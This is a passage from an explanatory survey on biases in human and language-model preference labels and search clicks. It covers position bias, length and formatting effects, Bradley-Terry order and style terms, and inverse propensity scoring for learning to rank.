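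Putting items in random order takes almost no effort and prevents drift from favouring one model or topic because its items came first, though it doesn't stop the drift itself. If annotators label one model's responses in March and another's in May, a change in their standards could look like a difference between the models. Mixing some March items into the May batch would reveal the change. However, random order separates similar items, and judging those together seemed to help TREC assessors stay consistent. Search evaluations also vary in how they order items. According to Sakai, Tao and colleagues, the NTCIR evaluation series in Japan has for over a decade shown assessors the documents most likely to be relevant first.

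A calibration set can restore some of that help. Annotators label a small fixed set before they start, then relabel it at intervals and discuss any answers that have changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against drift, but gives no figures on how well they work. Each session uses everyone's paid time, and annotators may remember their earlier answers. Discussion, like reviewing, can also override reasonable preferences, so calibration is better suited to applying written rules than to judging matters of taste.

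Timestamps and a code for each annotator are even easier to collect, because labelling software can record them automatically. Abdulmumin and colleagues needed both kinds of record to find the longer runs and the effect of time gaps. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably identify the annotator, and they usually leave out breaks, workload and earlier tasks. Detailed work histories raise privacy concerns, but a random code reveals little by itself. Without annotator codes, a developer who sees preferences change during a project can't tell whether the annotators changed their minds or different people took over.

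## Position bias and the effect of order on a choice

Annotators may favour a response because of where it appears on the screen. Search researchers call this position bias and have studied it mainly through clicks. To account for it, a repeated pair should show its two responses in reverse order. A result at the top of a search page can attract clicks because people never look at the results below it, or because they do look but trust the search engine to put the best result first. An annotator comparing two responses can hardly overlook one of them, but might still favour one side.

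### What searchers look at before they click

To separate the two routes, researchers need to know what people saw before they clicked. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. Five asked for a particular web page, such as the statistician Michael Jordan's homepage, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students wrote their own queries and didn't know the researchers were studying how they used the results page.

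The first phase had 34 Cornell undergraduates, 29 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. They mostly read from top to bottom. Students who clicked the third result had looked at the second in 83 percent of cases and the first in 74 percent. Results below the sixth got much less attention, probably because students usually had to scroll to reach them. Students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

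One explanation is that Google's first result was better. To test this, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and assigned them to three conditions. The "normal" group saw Google's own ranking, the "swapped" group saw it with the top two results exchanged, and the "reversed" group saw the page of about ten results in reverse order. None of the students suspected any change. Eye-tracking data was usable for only 6 students in the normal group and 5 in each of the other two.

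### Trust bias and quality bias

Judges separately ordered the results by how promising their titles and summaries looked. The table shows the number of pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. "First" means the result shown first, regardless of where Google ranked it.

| Condition | Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
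| Normal | First is better | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second is better | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Equally good | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | First is better | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second is better | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Equally good | 11 | 3 |

In the normal condition, students chose the better result 19 times out of 20 when it came first but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. If only relevance mattered, these rates would be equal. Across both conditions, students chose the first result on 20 of the 24 pages where the judges saw no difference. Joachims and colleagues call this preference for the first result trust bias.

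Some of these students may not have looked at the second result. In the first phase, only 57 percent of clicks on the first result came after the student had looked at the second, and the eye tracker's errors are too small to explain most of the rest. Clicking without looking further may also be a sign of trust, but this behavior would disappear if people had to read both results. The counts therefore probably overstate how much trust would affect someone who compares the two.

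The samples are also small. A few students contributed many pages each, and the significance test treats their clicks as independent. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), a longer version of the study, adds that the students were probably more skilled at searching than the average user.

In the reversed condition, students looked further down the page, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But they also chose worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average choice ranked 2.67 in the judges' order under the normal and swapped conditions and 3.27 under the reversed one. Joachims and colleagues call this second bias quality bias. Like a preference label, a click is evidence that a result looked better than its neighbours, but it doesn't show that the result was good.

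### Preferences from skipped results

Because clicks depend on position and on the surrounding results, Joachims and colleagues used them only to compare results on the same page. A student who clicks the first, third and fifth results has probably seen and rejected the second and fourth. The third result is therefore preferred to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth.

Preferences inferred in this way matched a judge's preference 80.8 percent of the time in the first phase, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time. Accuracy remained between about 80 and 88 percent in all three conditions of the second phase. The method is robust to trust bias because it counts a preference only when someone skips a higher result and clicks a lower one. It can't show that the top result belongs first, so learning from clicks on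 that result requires other methods.

Another rule, which assumes that a clicked result is better than an unclicked one just below it, agreed with the judges even more often in the first phase, 84.1 percent of the time. Its agreement fell to 67 percent under the swapped ranking and 70 percent under the reversed one. Google usually put better results first, so even a student who always clicked the top result would have matched the judges 62.4 percent of the time. When the better item tends to appear in the same position, someone who habitually picks that position can often agree with judges without comparing the items.

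### How annotators read two responses

Trust bias should be weaker in preference labelling. Google's users trusted its ranking because good results usually came first, whereas a response's side of the screen is unrelated to its quality if the software assigns sides at random. Telling annotators that the order is random would make this clear.

People can still miss something because of where it appears within a response. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people per pair. The software blurred the text and recorded what people read as they moved the mouse over words to reveal them. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected.

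Some skipping is harmless, because a bad opening may be enough to settle the choice. People who agreed with each other had also read about as much of the text as people who disagreed. But an annotator who stops early will miss a serious error in a response's last paragraph, and showing the responses in the opposite order won't help.

Side-by-side layout also changes how people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams and mouse movements to track online workers as they compared answers to their own questions. On average, workers moved through the left response faster than the right. They focused on the opening words of the right response and on text slightly further down in the left. With long responses, they spent more of their time on the early part, and some workers barely read the responses.

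The further workers read into the right response, the more likely they were to prefer it, up to a point. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people tend to finish a response they like. But reading further could also cause the preference, since workers may miss the strengths of a response they abandon early. In that case, a layout that makes one side easier to finish would favor that side.

### Order effects in human labels

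Differences in how people read two responses don't necessarily change which one they choose. de Langis and colleagues randomised which response appeared on which side and found no bias towards the first or second (p = 0.593). If their test compared the totals for the two positions, a split of about 50.5 to 49.5 over nearly 3,000 choices would produce that p-value. The totals could still be even if some people favoured the first response and others the second, and ten pairs per person are too few to detect such habits. *Cheems* (2025), a study of reward models for Chinese, also reports no significant position preference among its human annotators.

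In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare responses in ten Indian languages on smartphones, and repeated 10 percent of the pairs in the opposite order. The annotators were consistent more than 90 percent of the time on average, so position can't have decided many of their choices. ChatGPT users who rejudged pairs after three days were consistent 68 percent of the time. Part of the difference may be that the pairs in *PARIKSHA* were easier, since its 30 models varied widely in how well they handled these languages.

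HelpSteer2-Preference has a small imbalance that is harder to interpret. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a response read later may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses. Annotators also rated the second response as more helpful in 39.3 percent of pairs and the first in 33.9 percent. This fits the explanation based on model strength, but annotators could see both responses while rating them, so it doesn't rule out an effect of reading order. Randomizing the order of the responses would have prevented this ambiguity.

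Public evidence on human order effects is thin, but it suggests that the effects are small. It is thinnest for long responses, where partial reading is most likely to matter. De Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of their source material, and the responses they used averaged only 130 to 142 words. The same result may not hold when developers collect preferences on long reports or computer programs.

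### Order effects in language model judges

Developers often use language models instead of annotators to judge responses, and position strongly affects many of these judges. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several on pairs that people had already labelled. On average, the judges agreed with the human label 63.0 percent of the time when the response people preferred came first and 69.3 percent when it came second.

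Some individual effects are much larger than these averages. One judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with people on 27.5 percent of summary pairs when the summary people preferred came first and on 93.8 percent when it came second. It therefore chose the second summary about 83 percent of the time, and its average agreement over both orders was only about 61 percent. A small Mistral model tended to favour the first response. On pairs labelled for harmlessness, its agreement with people fell from 73.8 to 53.3 percent when the preferred response moved from first to second.

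He and colleagues suggest that judges may favour the second response because it is closer to the instruction at the end of the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, since other judges favour the first.

Newer judges vary just as much. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges departed from choosing each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, by 19.2. A good result for one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for another from the same company. Models that reason at length before answering did better than cheaper ones but still showed some bias.

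A judge with no overall lean toward either position can still change its verdict when the order changes. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner, and reversing the order changed 24 percent of verdicts for the most stable judge and 53 percent for the least stable. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. A researcher can separate position bias from inconsistency by comparing how often a judge picks the first slot in both orders with how often it picks the second slot in both. For the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, these figures were 15.0 and 4.2 percent, whereas random changes alone would make them about equal.

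A habit of favoring one position can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, as always clicking Google's top result would have done. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a model trained to compare two replies. The model appeared to match human choices 94.9 percent of the time, but the human-preferred reply had always come first in the test. When the researchers tried both orders, the model picked whichever reply came first in 75.8 percent of pairs.

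### An order term in the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 70 percent of the time when A comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The Bradley-Terry model can allow for this with an order term, g, which works like home advantage in sport:

- A first: log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + g
- A second: log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) − g

The log-odds of 70 percent are 0.85, and the log-odds of 50 percent are 0. Adding the two equations removes g, and subtracting them removes the scores:

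r(A) − r(B) = (0.85 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.42  
g = (0.85 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.42

With the effect of order removed, a score difference of 0.42 corresponds to an estimated 60 percent preference for A. The order term also implies that the first of two equally good responses wins 60 percent of the time.

This calculation needs many labels. With 100 labels in each order, the corrected preference could plausibly be from 53 to 67 percent. Most projects collect only one label per pair, but they can estimate a single order term from the whole dataset if they randomise the order and record it. If one model's responses always come first, the project can't separate that model's quality from the order effect.

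*BayesJudge* (2026) uses reversed pairs to estimate a separate order term for each model judge. A negative term means that the judge favours the second response. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An order term could reasonably be added when training a reward model on human labels, but it would have little to correct because the order effects measured in humans so far are small.

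A constant order term matters most when two responses are close in quality. If the order term g is 0.42 and two responses are equally good, moving one from first to second lowers its chance of being chosen from 60 to 40 percent. If people would choose a response 95 percent of the time without any order effect, the same move lowers its chance only from 97 to 93 percent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found this pattern in GPT-4, whose position bias almost disappeared when the two models it compared differed greatly in quality.

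But the order term may not be constant. In *PRIMEAPE*, position bias was more than three times as strong when judges compared relevance as when they compared naturalness. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first item 11 percent of the time in one run of a comparison and 49 percent of the time in another run the same day. An order term estimated from the first run would have badly overcorrected the second.

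### Random order, both orders and discarded verdicts

A developer can also deal with position bias by changing how the labels are collected or filtered. For the example above, the options give these results:

| Method | Estimated preference for A | Judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 70% | 1 |
| A always second | 50% | 1 |
| Random order | 60% | 1 |
| Random order with an order term | 60% | 1 |
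| Both orders, keeping every verdict | 60% | 2 |
| Both orders, discarding contradictions | 70% | 2 |

Randomizing the order takes no extra effort and keeps position from consistently helping one model. The bias remains in each label, but a moderate bias does little harm to a standard reward model, which scores each response separately, without information about order. A stronger bias makes preferences look weaker than they are. If A won 98 percent of the time when shown first and 60 percent when shown second, random order would give an average of 79 percent, while a model with the order term would estimate about 90 percent.

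Judging every pair in both orders balances the effect within each pair. With a model judge, this only doubles the computation, and it is probably worth doing because the biases are often large and hard to predict. With people, it halves the number of different pairs that a budget can cover, and anyone who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer. A developer who already wants two labels per pair can avoid both problems by showing the pair to two annotators in opposite orders. Otherwise, randomizing the order of every pair and repeating about a tenth of them in reverse, as in *PARIKSHA*, should be enough to reveal a serious bias.

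A model that reads both responses together can also learn during training to favor a response because of its position. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on each pair in both orders. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 86.8 when trained on each pair in only one order.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, adjusted the reward for position bias while training a model to judge creative writing. If the model favoured the first response in 60 percent of a batch, they multiplied the reward for correctly choosing the first response by 0.8 and the reward for correctly choosing the second by 1.2. The model therefore received a larger reward for correct choices in the position it currently favoured less.

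Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order is the most wasteful option. To prepare earlier training examples, Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept only the 500 it judged correctly both times. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a model picked the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. In one version, its choice stayed the same in every order for only 46 percent of prompts. On those prompts, its advantage over random choice was more than twice as large as on the full set. The filter keeps the prompts the model handles well and doesn't improve its judgment on the rest, so a developer who reports accuracy only on the kept prompts will overstate the model's reliability.

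Discarding also exaggerates preferences. In the example, A wins both times with probability 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, and B wins both times with probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, if the two judgments are independent. The other half of the pairs produce contradictory verdicts. Among the pairs that remain, A wins 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 70 percent, although the corrected preference is 60 percent. The reason is that the order term cancels but the score difference counts twice:

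(r(A) − r(B) + g) + (r(A) − r(B) − g) = 2 × (r(A) − r(B))

A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would rank A and B correctly but learn a score gap twice as large as it should be. Policy training would then favour A too strongly. Keeping both verdicts avoids this, because a contradictory pair provides one label in favour of each response and pulls their scores together.

Allowing ties gives a judge another option for close pairs, but makes consistency easier to misread. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts "Equal" in both orders as a consistent verdict, so a judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent without ever choosing a winner. The paper also reports how often a judge picks the same winner in both orders, a rate that would be zero for that judge.

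## Presentation bias from length, formatting and appearance

Presentation bias is the effect of features such as length, headings and tone on a person's choice, beyond the quality of the item. Randomising the order of two responses doesn't remove it, because each response keeps these features on either side of the screen. It is harder to isolate than position bias because a longer answer may really be more complete, whereas the side of the screen has no bearing on quality. Not all search papers use the term this way. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, for example, defines presentation bias as an effect of position.

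### Captions that attract clicks

A search engine describes each result with a caption, which consists of a title, a web address and a short extract called a snippet. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) used logs from Microsoft's Windows Live search engine to find out which captions draw clicks. They looked for inversions, which are pairs of neighbouring results where more people clicked the lower one first. People tend to favour the higher result, so an inversion suggests something about the lower one attracted them.

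The researchers found 355 inversions for which assessors had graded both pages, after looking at the pages rather than the captions. The lower page had the better grade in only about a third of them, so greater relevance doesn't explain most of these inversions. The grades were equal in 38 percent, and in 29 percent people had favoured the less relevant page.

The researchers then compared nearly 5,000 inversions with ordinary pairs in similar positions and with similar numbers of clicks. For each caption feature, they took the pairs in which one result had an advantage and counted how often it was the lower result:

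| Advantage | Lower result had it: inversions | Lower result had it: ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Title matches more of the query's words | 59% | 49% |
| Web address is the query itself | 60% | 34% |
| Caption includes the word "official" | 60% | 38% |
| Snippet reads like prose, not a list of words | 55% | 39% |
| Long snippet against a very short one | 77% | 43% |

The last row is based on only 54 pairs. The comparison also did not control for relevance, which probably explains part of the pattern, because someone who types a company's name usually wants the site whose address matches it.

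Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010) studied how bolding words that match the query in search results affects clicks. According to *Fast and Reliable Online Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Hofmann, 2013), they collected clicks with FairPairs, which reduces position bias by randomly swapping neighbouring results, and compared the clicks with editors' judgments. Results with more bold words got more clicks than similar results with fewer.

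Hofmann used this finding to correct click data. A regression on about 420,000 query-page pairs predicted clicks from a page's relevance grade, position and caption, and clicks on results with attractive captions then counted for less. For example, if a short web address adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a click and a heavily bolded title adds 0.7, together they multiply the odds by e^1.1, or about 3, so a click on that result counts as about a third of a click.

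Hofmann applied the correction to six live comparisons of ranking methods at a commercial search engine. It generally reduced the differences between the methods, and one method's lead disappeared under one of the two scoring rules. But there is little evidence that the corrected results were more accurate. In 86 cases where users had clicked different pages for the same query, Hofmann asked people which page they preferred. The best version of the correction matched their preference in 47 cases, only slightly more than the 43 expected by chance.

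### Length, formatting and tone in preference labels

Early work on presentation bias in preference data focused on length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Saito and others showed in 2023 that longer responses tended to win in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Newer data shows the same tendency. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. A response won 67 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other response, and 20 percent when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Most pairs differ by much less, which may be why *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its human preferences as consistent but modest.

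Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured several features together. They analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a website where the French government lets the public compare chatbots. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a response has one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent, after allowing for which models wrote the two responses:

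| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headings | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% (not significant) |
| Length | – | – | +8% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +17% |

Each effect is small. An 11 percent rise in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50 to 52.6 percent. The formatting estimates shrink from left to right because long responses also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

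Tone also predicts votes. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, used a language model in 2025 to classify the tone of responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These categories measure cheerfulness rather than confidence, but Kim et al. (2024) and Metzger et al. (2024) reported that people can prefer inaccurate answers that seem certain or authoritative.

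Scale AI found that users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. It suspects that users associate a delay with careful thought, but says that unmeasured differences could also explain the result.

Training can turn a slight preference for length into a strong one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Eisenstein and others that found this in RLHF. The formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × score), shows how it can happen. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to a response's score for each standard deviation of extra length, and nothing else in the score depends on length. If two responses would otherwise be equally likely to be preferred, making one a standard deviation longer raises its chance only to 52.5 percent. But if the original model's response lengths follow a bell curve, training lengthens the average response by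 β × 0.1 standard deviations. When β is 20, that is two standard deviations, which makes the average response longer than about 98 percent of the original model's responses.

### Style terms in the Bradley-Terry model

The main correction adds style differences to the Bradley-Terry model, much as an order term allows for position. Chatbot Arena introduced this method, called style control, in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give a formula that amounts to

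log-odds that model A's response wins = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

Here s is a model's strength, each d is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's estimated effect. The features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. Li and colleagues divided the difference in length by the two responses' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between short responses. The result is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, for responses of 40 and 20 tokens, and 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens.

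Compar:IA estimates that one standard deviation more bold text raises a response's odds of winning by 19 percent, which corresponds to a γ of 0.17. Suppose model A beats model B 55 percent of the time, and A's responses always have one standard deviation more bold text than B's. The observed log-odds are 0.20. Subtracting 0.17 leaves 0.03, so the regression predicts that A would win about 51 percent of the time if both used the same amount of bold text. The regression can separate γ from the models' strengths because each model uses more bold text in some responses than in others.

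Controlling for style can change a leaderboard considerably. On Chatbot Arena, it moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. On Scale AI's leaderboard, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Controlling for the full set of style terms moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places. Small style effects can cause these shifts when models are close in strength and some format nearly every response heavily.

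A developer could apply the method to reward models by including a length term during training and leaving it out when scoring the policy's responses, but similar methods have had discouraging results. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how Bu and others tested two corrections: balancing response lengths in the training data, and giving the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer response. Correcting for length alone may also push the policy towards other features that annotators like, which is the substitution in the paper's title.

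### When style is part of quality

The failures on those prompts point to a basic difference between search captions and chat responses. Bold words in a caption don't improve the page it describes, and an assessor can judge that page without seeing the caption. With chat, annotators judge the response itself, and headings or an extra example may make it more useful. Discounting clicks on attractive captions is therefore fairly safe, but discounting votes for long responses may remove real differences in quality.

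Suppose voters care only about whether an answer explains every step, and a full explanation takes more words. Length will then predict their votes. Style control would attribute those votes to length and rate models that explain things well lower than they deserve. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

The evidence so far gives this objection some weight. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with outside benchmarks and found no good evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better, so they recommend publishing both versions. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that models with higher benchmark scores also appealed more to users, but this relationship weakened by about half after controlling for features of the responses. Better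 models may therefore win votes partly through better formatting, but the halving doesn't show how much formatting contributed, because those features also included accuracy.

The value of length also depends on the prompt. In the same study, a response one standard deviation longer than its opponent won 60 percent of the time on some prompts and 66 percent on others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that summaries should be more concise than creative writing. A single length coefficient averages over these differences, so a leaderboard should at least estimate separate coefficients for different kinds of prompt. Who writes the prompt can matter too. Medical experts may ask more technical questions than other users, get more detailed answers, and like detail more. An analysis that ignores expertise would then overstate how much other people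 like detail.

One way to answer the objection is to change the style and keep the content fixed, which is straightforward for formatting. A developer could show each annotator, at random, either a response with bold text and headings or the same words as plain text, against the same opponent. If formatting raises the win rate from 50 to 54 percent, about 2,500 labels for each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

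Length is harder to vary on its own, since cutting words usually cuts content too. Even a clean experiment shows only that a feature changes people's choices, not whether that effect is a bias. If headings help readers find what they need, for example, a developer may want to reward headings.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened under different conditions. They treat the pair of responses as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome, then ask how the choice would change if one feature of a response were different. Existing labels can be used to estimate this only if the features occur in enough different combinations. Answers that are both complete and brief are rare, so it is hard to separate the effect of completeness from the effect of length in ordinary preference data.

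They therefore recommend deliberately varying particular features of responses when collecting labels. A developer could generate brief answers that cover everything and long answers padded with repetition, and have annotators compare both with ordinary responses. If annotators prefer the padded answers to shorter ones with the same information, they are favoring length itself. If they prefer the brief, complete answers to longer ones that leave something out, they are responding to completeness, and a penalty on length would remove some of what they value.

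## Click models and inverse propensity correction

Search engines record far more clicks than the number of judgments any company could pay assessors to make, so developers would like to train rankers, the programs that order results, on clicks. The main obstacle is that a result's position affects how often people click it. The preferences that Joachims, Granka and colleagues inferred from skipped results only partly avoid this problem, because they can only show that people preferred a lower result to a higher one. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) note that a ranker trained on such preferences tends to reverse the order it started from. They instead estimate how likely people were to see each result, then give more weight to clicks on results that few people see.

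### Two models of how people read results

Methods of this kind usually assume that people click a result only if they have looked at it and found it relevant. Researchers call this the examination hypothesis. The position-based model adds that the chance of looking at a result depends only on its rank:

P(click) = P(seen at that rank) × P(relevant)

If half of users look at the third result, and 40 percent of those who look find it relevant, then 20 percent of all users click it.

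The cascade model describes people who read from the top, click the first relevant result and leave. Their chance of seeing a result therefore depends on the results above it. Suppose three results are relevant to 50, 40 and 30 percent of users. Everyone sees the first, 50 percent reach the second and 30 percent reach the third. If the search engine replaces the first result with one relevant to 90 percent of users, only 10 percent reach the second and 6 percent the third. Under the position-based model, this replacement would not change how many people see the other results.

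*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested which account fits real users by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. Simple position models fitted poorly, and the cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. But its basic form allows only one click per search, and in data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, about 28 percent of searches with any click had at least two. Later models account for people skipping results or continuing to read after a click.

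The position-based model is still the usual basis for correcting clicks, probably because it needs only one number per rank. It works less well when people don't behave as it assumes. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) trained rankers on simulated clicks with a position-based correction. The rankers performed considerably worse when the simulated users followed a cascade-type model than when the users followed the position-based one.

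### Inverse propensity scoring

Let p be the propensity, which here is the chance that people see a result at the rank where it appeared, and let r be the chance that they find it relevant. Under the position-based model, the average number of clicks per showing is p × r. If each click counts as 1 ÷ p instead of 1, the average becomes

p × r × (1 ÷ p) = r

and position drops out. This is inverse propensity scoring, a method that Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel took from causal inference. A result without a click adds zero, so the developer never has to find out whether the user rejected it or didn't see it.

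Suppose people see rank 1 in 80 percent of searches and rank 5 in 20 percent:

| | Document at rank 1 | Document at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 240 | 80 |
| Weight of each click | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 400 |
| Corrected relevance | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The document at rank 1 got three times as many clicks, but the document at rank 5 is the more relevant of the two.

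This example shows each document 1,000 times, but the method also works when no query repeats, as in searches of a person's own email. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel score a new ranking by adding up the ranks of the relevant documents, so a lower total is better. To estimate that total from clicks, they divide each clicked document's new rank by the propensity of the rank where it was clicked, then add the results. Suppose a user clicked one document at rank 1 and another at rank 5. A new ranking that puts the first document at rank 1 and the other at rank 2 scores 1 ÷ 0.8 + 2 ÷ 0.2 = 11.25. Swapping the two gives a better score, 2 ÷ 0.8 + 1 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5. Training on many such searches moves documents up if they were clicked at ranks where few people look.

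Clicks also have an advantage over assessors' judgments, because each one comes from the person who typed the query.

### When the correction fails

Inverse propensity scoring gives the right answer on average only if the propensities are correct, every relevant document has some chance of being seen, and that chance doesn't depend on how relevant the document is.

Small errors in the propensities can change the result. In the example, the document at rank 5 is more relevant than the one at rank 1 only if people see rank 5 less than about 27 percent of the time. If they actually saw it 30 percent of the time, its relevance would be 0.27, and the document at rank 1 would be more relevant.

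Zero propensities are common because a search engine shows only its top results. Nobody can click a document that isn't shown, so no weighting of clicks can estimate its relevance. *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two responses. A developer can vary the rankings enough that every relevant document sometimes appears, which is expensive. Or the developer can model how the old ranker chose what to show, which replaces the missing data with assumptions.

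The chance of being seen can also depend on the document itself. The research on captions found that words matching the query attract clicks, but those words are also evidence that a page is relevant. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *LBD* that when the same features affect both attention and relevance, a model can divide a click rate between the two in infinitely many ways. In the extreme case, it can fit every click perfectly by attributing all differences to attention and giving every document the same relevance. Their remedy limits how much estimated attention can differ between similar documents. It also switches off the correction at random during part of training, so the ranker must explain some clicks by itself. Both steps rely on attention varying less between documents than relevance does.

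### Small propensities and high variance

Even with correct propensities, a few clicks with large weights can dominate the estimate. For n showings with click rate c, the standard error of the corrected relevance is

√(c × (1 − c) ÷ n) ÷ p

The standard error is 0.017 for the document at rank 1, so its true relevance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.33. For the document at rank 5, the standard error is 0.043 and the plausible range is 0.32 to 0.48. The document at rank 5 would need about 6.5 times as many showings for its estimate to be as precise.

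Further down the page, the estimates become almost useless. If only 1 percent of people see rank 20, a document there with a relevance of 0.40 gets about 4 clicks in 1,000 showings. The correction counts each click as 100, so one click more or less moves the estimate by 0.10. The plausible range runs from about 0.01 to 0.79.

Developers often limit this by clipping, which raises every propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, no click gets a weight above 10. The estimate for the document at rank 20 becomes much steadier, but it settles at about 0.04, a tenth of the true value. Clipping therefore restores some of the position bias that the weights were meant to remove.

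### Estimating propensities

The most direct way to measure propensities is to shuffle the results. If the order is random, documents at every rank are equally relevant on average, so any difference in click rates must come from position. But shuffling puts bad results at the top of the page. Ai, Bi and colleagues add in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* that a company has to repeat the experiment whenever its page design or its users' habits change.

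Random swaps do less damage. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel swap the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches, then compare how often people click the same documents at the two ranks. If the documents get 300 clicks at rank 1 and 75 at rank 5 from equal numbers of showings, people are a quarter as likely to see rank 5 as rank 1. This gives only the ratio between the propensities, but that is enough to put documents in order. Setting the propensity of rank 1 to 1 and that of rank 5 to 0.25 changes the relevances in the example to 0.24 and 0.32, which still puts the second document ahead by a third.

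A company may already have the data it needs to estimate how position affects clicks. Search engines constantly test new rankers on some of their users, so the same document often appears at different ranks for the same query. Researchers can compare its click rates at those ranks without altering anyone's results. But the changes in rank aren't random, which can bias the comparison. If an engine moves a page up for users who are likely to want it, for example, the extra clicks will look like an effect of position.

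Developers can also estimate propensities and train the ranker at the same time. Ai and colleagues observe that dividing click rates by propensities gives an estimate of relevance, and dividing them by relevance gives an estimate of propensities. Their dual learning algorithm uses each estimate to improve the other. In their experiments with simulated and real clicks, it outperformed methods that estimated propensities from shuffled results.

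Another approach, regression-based expectation-maximisation, fills in what the developer can't observe. Suppose the current estimates are a relevance of 0.4 and a 20 percent chance of being seen, and the user doesn't click. The probability that the document is relevant anyway is

0.4 × (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.35

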